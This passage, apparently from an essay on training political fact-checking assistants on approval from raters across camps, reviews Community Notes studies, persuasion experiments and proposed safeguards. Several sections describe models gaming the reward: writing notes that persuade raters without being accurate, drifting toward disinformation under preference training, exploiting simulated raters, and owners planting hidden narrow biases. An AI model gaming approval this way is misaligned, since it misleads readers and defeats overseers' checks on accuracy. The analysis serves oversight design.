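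Agreement among models also doesn't establish agreement among political camps. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) describes a panel in which nine models from eight American and Chinese laboratories rate political positions. It warns that the models were trained on much of the same web text, so researchers have to test whether their views really differ.

Other systems draft statements for groups. The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, reads group members' written opinions and looks for a statement they will endorse. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that 56.2% of its statements did not match the majority's position on the question, and the rates for three ordinary models were about the same or higher. A consensus statement doesn't have to side with the majority, and these were questions of public policy. But just as a consensus statement can hide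 where a group stands, a fact-check can win acceptance from both camps by avoiding a verdict.

*CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had a model weigh conflicting Community Notes on the same post and decide whether to support or reject the post. It matched the crowd's outcome 86.0% of the time. The crowd had approved a note calling the post misleading in 81.5% of cases, so a system that rejected every post would have scored 81.5%. When supported and rejected posts are given equal weight, CoVer's accuracy falls to 64.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the test had the same mix as the full dataset, CoVer recognised only about 30% of the posts it should have supported. The correct answers were also based on raters' judgments, so accuracy here means agreement with the raters, not necessarily with the facts.

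An assistant could instead show how each camp rated its answer. X already gives some AI writers running counts of ratings from the left, middle and right. The partisan chatbots built by He and colleagues similarly marked each cited outlet with a blue or red badge. Showing each camp's ratings would let readers see disagreement that a single score hides, though it might also encourage them to follow their own side.

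### Do the raters represent the camps?

Both camps could reasonably trust an assistant trained on cross-viewpoint approval only if the raters represented both camps and still approved of its answers after learning who made it. Their approval would also have to remain tied to the truth as the model was optimized for approval. Finally, the owner would have to be unable to change the model secretly.

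The viewpoint factor roughly tracks left and right in the United States, and raters at opposite ends disagree. But some raters contribute far more ratings than others. Andreou and Sirivianos found a Gini coefficient of 0.718 for ratings per person, where 0 means everyone casts the same number and 1 means one person casts them all. That is about as unequal as if 10% of raters cast 82% of the ratings. A reward model trained on this data would learn mostly from the most active raters.

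Developers could correct for that by weighting the ratings, or by recruiting equal numbers from each side, as the Supernotes experiment did. A division that the software doesn't record would be harder to correct for. A simulated juror with a single viewpoint number can't represent the second dimension that Andreou and Sirivianos found, which may reflect trust in institutions.

General-purpose reward models have a similar weakness. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that they matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to favour a particular group's preferences did not solve the problem. A jury trained on real rating histories may do better, but it would still imitate people who volunteer to rate notes.

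The raters' approval may not carry over to everyone else. In Twitter's 2022 survey, far more Democrats than Republicans found the bridging notes helpful. The raters therefore reflect a real division between the camps but are not a reliable sample of either.

### Approval when people know the maker

People might like an answer until they learn which company's model wrote it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a strong version of this problem on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources. A stronger warning also described the possible political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and included a photograph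 of him beside a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder warning (23% less) and 0.86 after the stronger one (28% less). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1% after the stronger warning. Those people also argued more with ChatGPT and were less willing to repeat the exercise. The effect did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats.

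The milder warning reduced persuasion nearly as much, so the accusation of slanted training probably mattered more than Altman's politics. Participants in every group knew they were talking to ChatGPT, so the experiment tested an accusation of bias rather than just the disclosure of a name. But any assistant that rules on political claims will face such accusations. More encouragingly, most of the persuasive effect remained, and He and colleagues' partisan bots also changed minds across party lines.

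Labeling the assistant as a member of the user's own camp isn't a safe alternative. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people whose chatbot took a stance that clashed with its stated group identity trusted AI less than people whose chatbot shared their identity and agreed with them. The researchers had not planned this comparison. If the result holds for fact-checking, an assistant that a camp regards as its own could lose trust whenever it rules against that camp.

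X could at least tell raters which company's model wrote an answer, so that they take the company into account when rating it. But training couldn't remove a penalty that came only from the name. If Grok's name lowers Democrats' support for every draft by the same amount, better wording may make up for some of the loss but couldn't prevent it.

### When approval drifts from truth

Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides experimental evidence of a similar risk. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write messages that a simulated audience of 20 people would prefer. The table shows results for the training method that also taught the models to predict the audience's reasons.

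| Task | Model | Win rate against its original version | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election messages | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Election messages | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Disinformation increased in three of the four cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. In the fourth, Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. El and Zou rewarded whatever the majority preferred. A reward that requires support from both camps should be harder to exploit, because one side usually has a motive to look for errors.

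Training an assistant to win approval from both camps can still make the approved notes less accurate. In the earlier invented example, raters from both camps approved 27% of the 1,000 accurate notes and 3.5% of the 1,000 inaccurate ones, so 89% of the approved notes were accurate. Suppose training makes all the drafts more appealing, and approval rises to 40% for accurate notes and 10% for inaccurate ones. The number of approved notes would grow from 305 to 500, which would look like a success, but only 80% of them would be accurate.

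Studies of real raters are both concerning and reassuring. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that an automated review of notes on health posts disagreed with raters about the correctness of 14.0% of the notes they had found helpful, though this figure partly reflects the automated reviewer's own mistakes. Two experts then examined 89 notes that the review had judged relevant but incorrect. The recurring problems were sources that didn't support the claim, misread sources and conclusions that went too far, all of which a fluent model could easily learn to hide.

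Raters don't seem to favor persuasive writing in general. *Truth with a Twist* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.039) between a note's use of persuasion techniques and its helpfulness rating. Notes that oversimplified causes or consequences were rated somewhat more helpful than others, while notes with patriotic appeals were rated less helpful. A model trained on these ratings might therefore learn to sound neutral while leaving out complications.

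Raters may also give weak signals about difficult claims. According to *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), they were slightly more likely to fault notes for missing key points when a claim was hard to check, but no more likely to mark the notes as incorrect. A model could respond by researching such claims more thoroughly or by learning to avoid them.

Factual challenges improved the Collaborative Notes. Zhang and colleagues had three annotators check 500 outcomes in CoVer's dataset, and the majority agreed with 94.2% of them. Approval and accuracy are clearly related, but training risks favoring approval over accuracy in cases where they differ.

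For the ballot post, that pressure could lead the model to give a bland answer such as "Voter rolls change over time, and the county publishes official figures." Few people in either camp would object, but the answer doesn't address whether the county counted more ballots than it had voters. The model could also cite only the source that raters like best and omit a later correction. Either answer might earn a high predicted score.

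Simulated raters make this problem worse because the model can learn to exploit their weaknesses. The Supernotes jury was trained on notes that people wrote before any model was optimized for its ratings, so its predictions may fail on drafts from a model that was. X faces a similar risk because it used Community Notes data to train both CN Grok and the filter that predicts how helpful CN Grok's drafts are. Both may miss the same errors, although people still rate the drafts that pass the filter.

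Real approval also changes over time. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that after X displays notes, raters with dissimilar viewpoints turn against some of them, and those notes then disappear. Recalculating the scores without those raters raised the scores of the notes that had disappeared the most. A jury trained mainly on early ratings would not predict this opposition, because it comes after a note is public, when the note matters most.

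### Changes that nobody can see

Outsiders could use the code and ratings that X publishes to check a reward calculated from real ratings, but not to check what the model learned from that reward. Miller and colleagues mention releasing the training code for several smaller models in X's AI writer, but only the prompts for CN Grok.

A published prompt can't show that a model is unbiased, because the model may behave in ways that no instruction describes, as Grok 4 did when it looked up Elon Musk's opinions. An owner could also train a narrow bias into the model, perhaps about a single company or candidate, while both camps still approved of its answers on everything else.

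Outside auditors could put the same matched claims to the public assistant every day and report sudden changes. The owner could help by dating each version and keeping old versions available. This would expose large changes, but auditors might miss a narrow bias if they didn't ask about the right subject. Of the four conditions, current assistants most clearly fail this one, and training on rater feedback does nothing to fix that.

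### Proposed safeguards

Li and colleagues' main safeguard is to let only humans rate notes, whether people or AI wrote them. This limits the damage from a bad reward model, because the drafts it scores highest still have to convince real people. An assistant that answers immediately gives up much of this protection, so developers would need to check it regularly against new human ratings. They should keep some of those ratings out of training. If the approval predicted by the reward model kept rising while approval in the held-out ratings stayed flat, developers would know that training was only improving the assistant's score with the reward model.

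Li and colleagues would also reward drafts that try a new style or line of research, to prevent blandness. That should produce more variety, but an original answer can still be wrong. A separate accuracy check would address errors more directly. Collaborative Notes already rejects drafts that score poorly on an AI model's estimate of accuracy, though that model may make the same errors as the writer.

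Another proposal is to have two AIs debate a note, one attacking its sources and reasoning and the other defending it, while a human rater decides. The debate could help a busy rater notice that the 50,100 figure dates from April, but it would help less if both AIs had read the same mistaken county page. Li and colleagues also recommend verifying that each rater is a distinct person. This would stop someone from running a hundred accounts, but large numbers of sincere partisans could still reject a correct answer.

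### The ballot post in a combined design

In an illustrative design, a user asks about the ballot post. Within a minute, the assistant replies that the 50,100 figure dates from April and that the election-day roll listed 61,000 voters, more than the 52,300 ballots counted. The reply links to the roll and carries the label "unrated".

The software saves this answer and gives it to everyone who asks about the same claim. Otherwise users would receive many slightly different replies, and none would collect enough ratings. Li and colleagues similarly suggest reusing approved notes on new posts, with a separate way for users to object that a note doesn't fit. Such objections would be important if the rumour spread to another county, where the numbers would be different.

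The system then invites raters at random from both sides of the viewpoint scale and tells them who made the assistant. It waits for 12 ratings from each side before applying X's formula and display thresholds. The table shows three possible results with the same settings as the earlier example: an overall average of 0.2, raters of ordinary generosity, and viewpoint factors of −0.5 and +0.5.

| Raters at −0.5 | Raters at +0.5 | Note score | Answer's viewpoint factor | Label |
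|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 helpful, 1 somewhat | 6 helpful, 5 somewhat, 1 not | 0.46 | −0.19 | Agreed |
| 12 helpful | 3 helpful, 2 somewhat, 7 not | 0.34 | −0.51 | Disputed |
| 5 helpful | 1 helpful | Not calculated | Not calculated | Not enough ratings |

If both sides rejected the answer, the assistant would have to research the claim again. In all three cases in the table, the answer and its link stay visible. If the county corrected its roll, the assistant would write a new answer, which would start unrated. Collaborative Notes similarly treats each revision as a new note.

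The first reply is only as accurate as the assistant's research. Answers labeled "agreed" should be more reliable, except when both camps believe the same mistake. A hostile camp's refusal to agree is almost no evidence that an answer is wrong, but readers may still take the "disputed" label as a warning. Its wording would have to make clear that raters disagree, not that the facts are in doubt.

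The design keeps the assistant's speed and wide coverage, but labels would take hours to appear, and most answers might never get a useful one. About 24,000 posts a day enter X's largest feed for AI writers. Labelling them all, with 24 ratings each, would take about 585,000 ratings a day. The whole system collects very roughly 94,000 to 280,000 a day, judging from X's daily output of displayed notes and R Street's counts of ratings per displayed note. X would therefore have to reserve raters for the most widely seen claims.

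Even with enough raters, many political answers would remain disputed, like the notes that DiResta examined on the Spencer Pratt rumour. Under this design, readers would have seen an answer to the rumour labelled "disputed" instead of nothing. That is better for readers willing to check the county's records, but it abandons the principle that X shows only what both sides accept.

This could reduce the system's legitimacy somewhat, because people who distrust the assistant would see many answers still displayed after their own side had rejected them. On the other hand, the "agreed" label would make it clear to readers that opponents had approved an answer, which the heading on Community Notes doesn't. Finding out which effect is larger would require an experiment.

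Organised raters would have less power over the assistant's answers than they have over notes. The saboteurs that Truong and colleagues simulated could hide good notes, but here they could only keep an answer from being labelled "agreed", and inviting raters at random would make that harder. Someone could still publish a false page for the assistant to find. The assistant's owner would keep the most power, since it could alter the model or choose which answers to send to raters, and the published ratings would reveal only the choice of answers.
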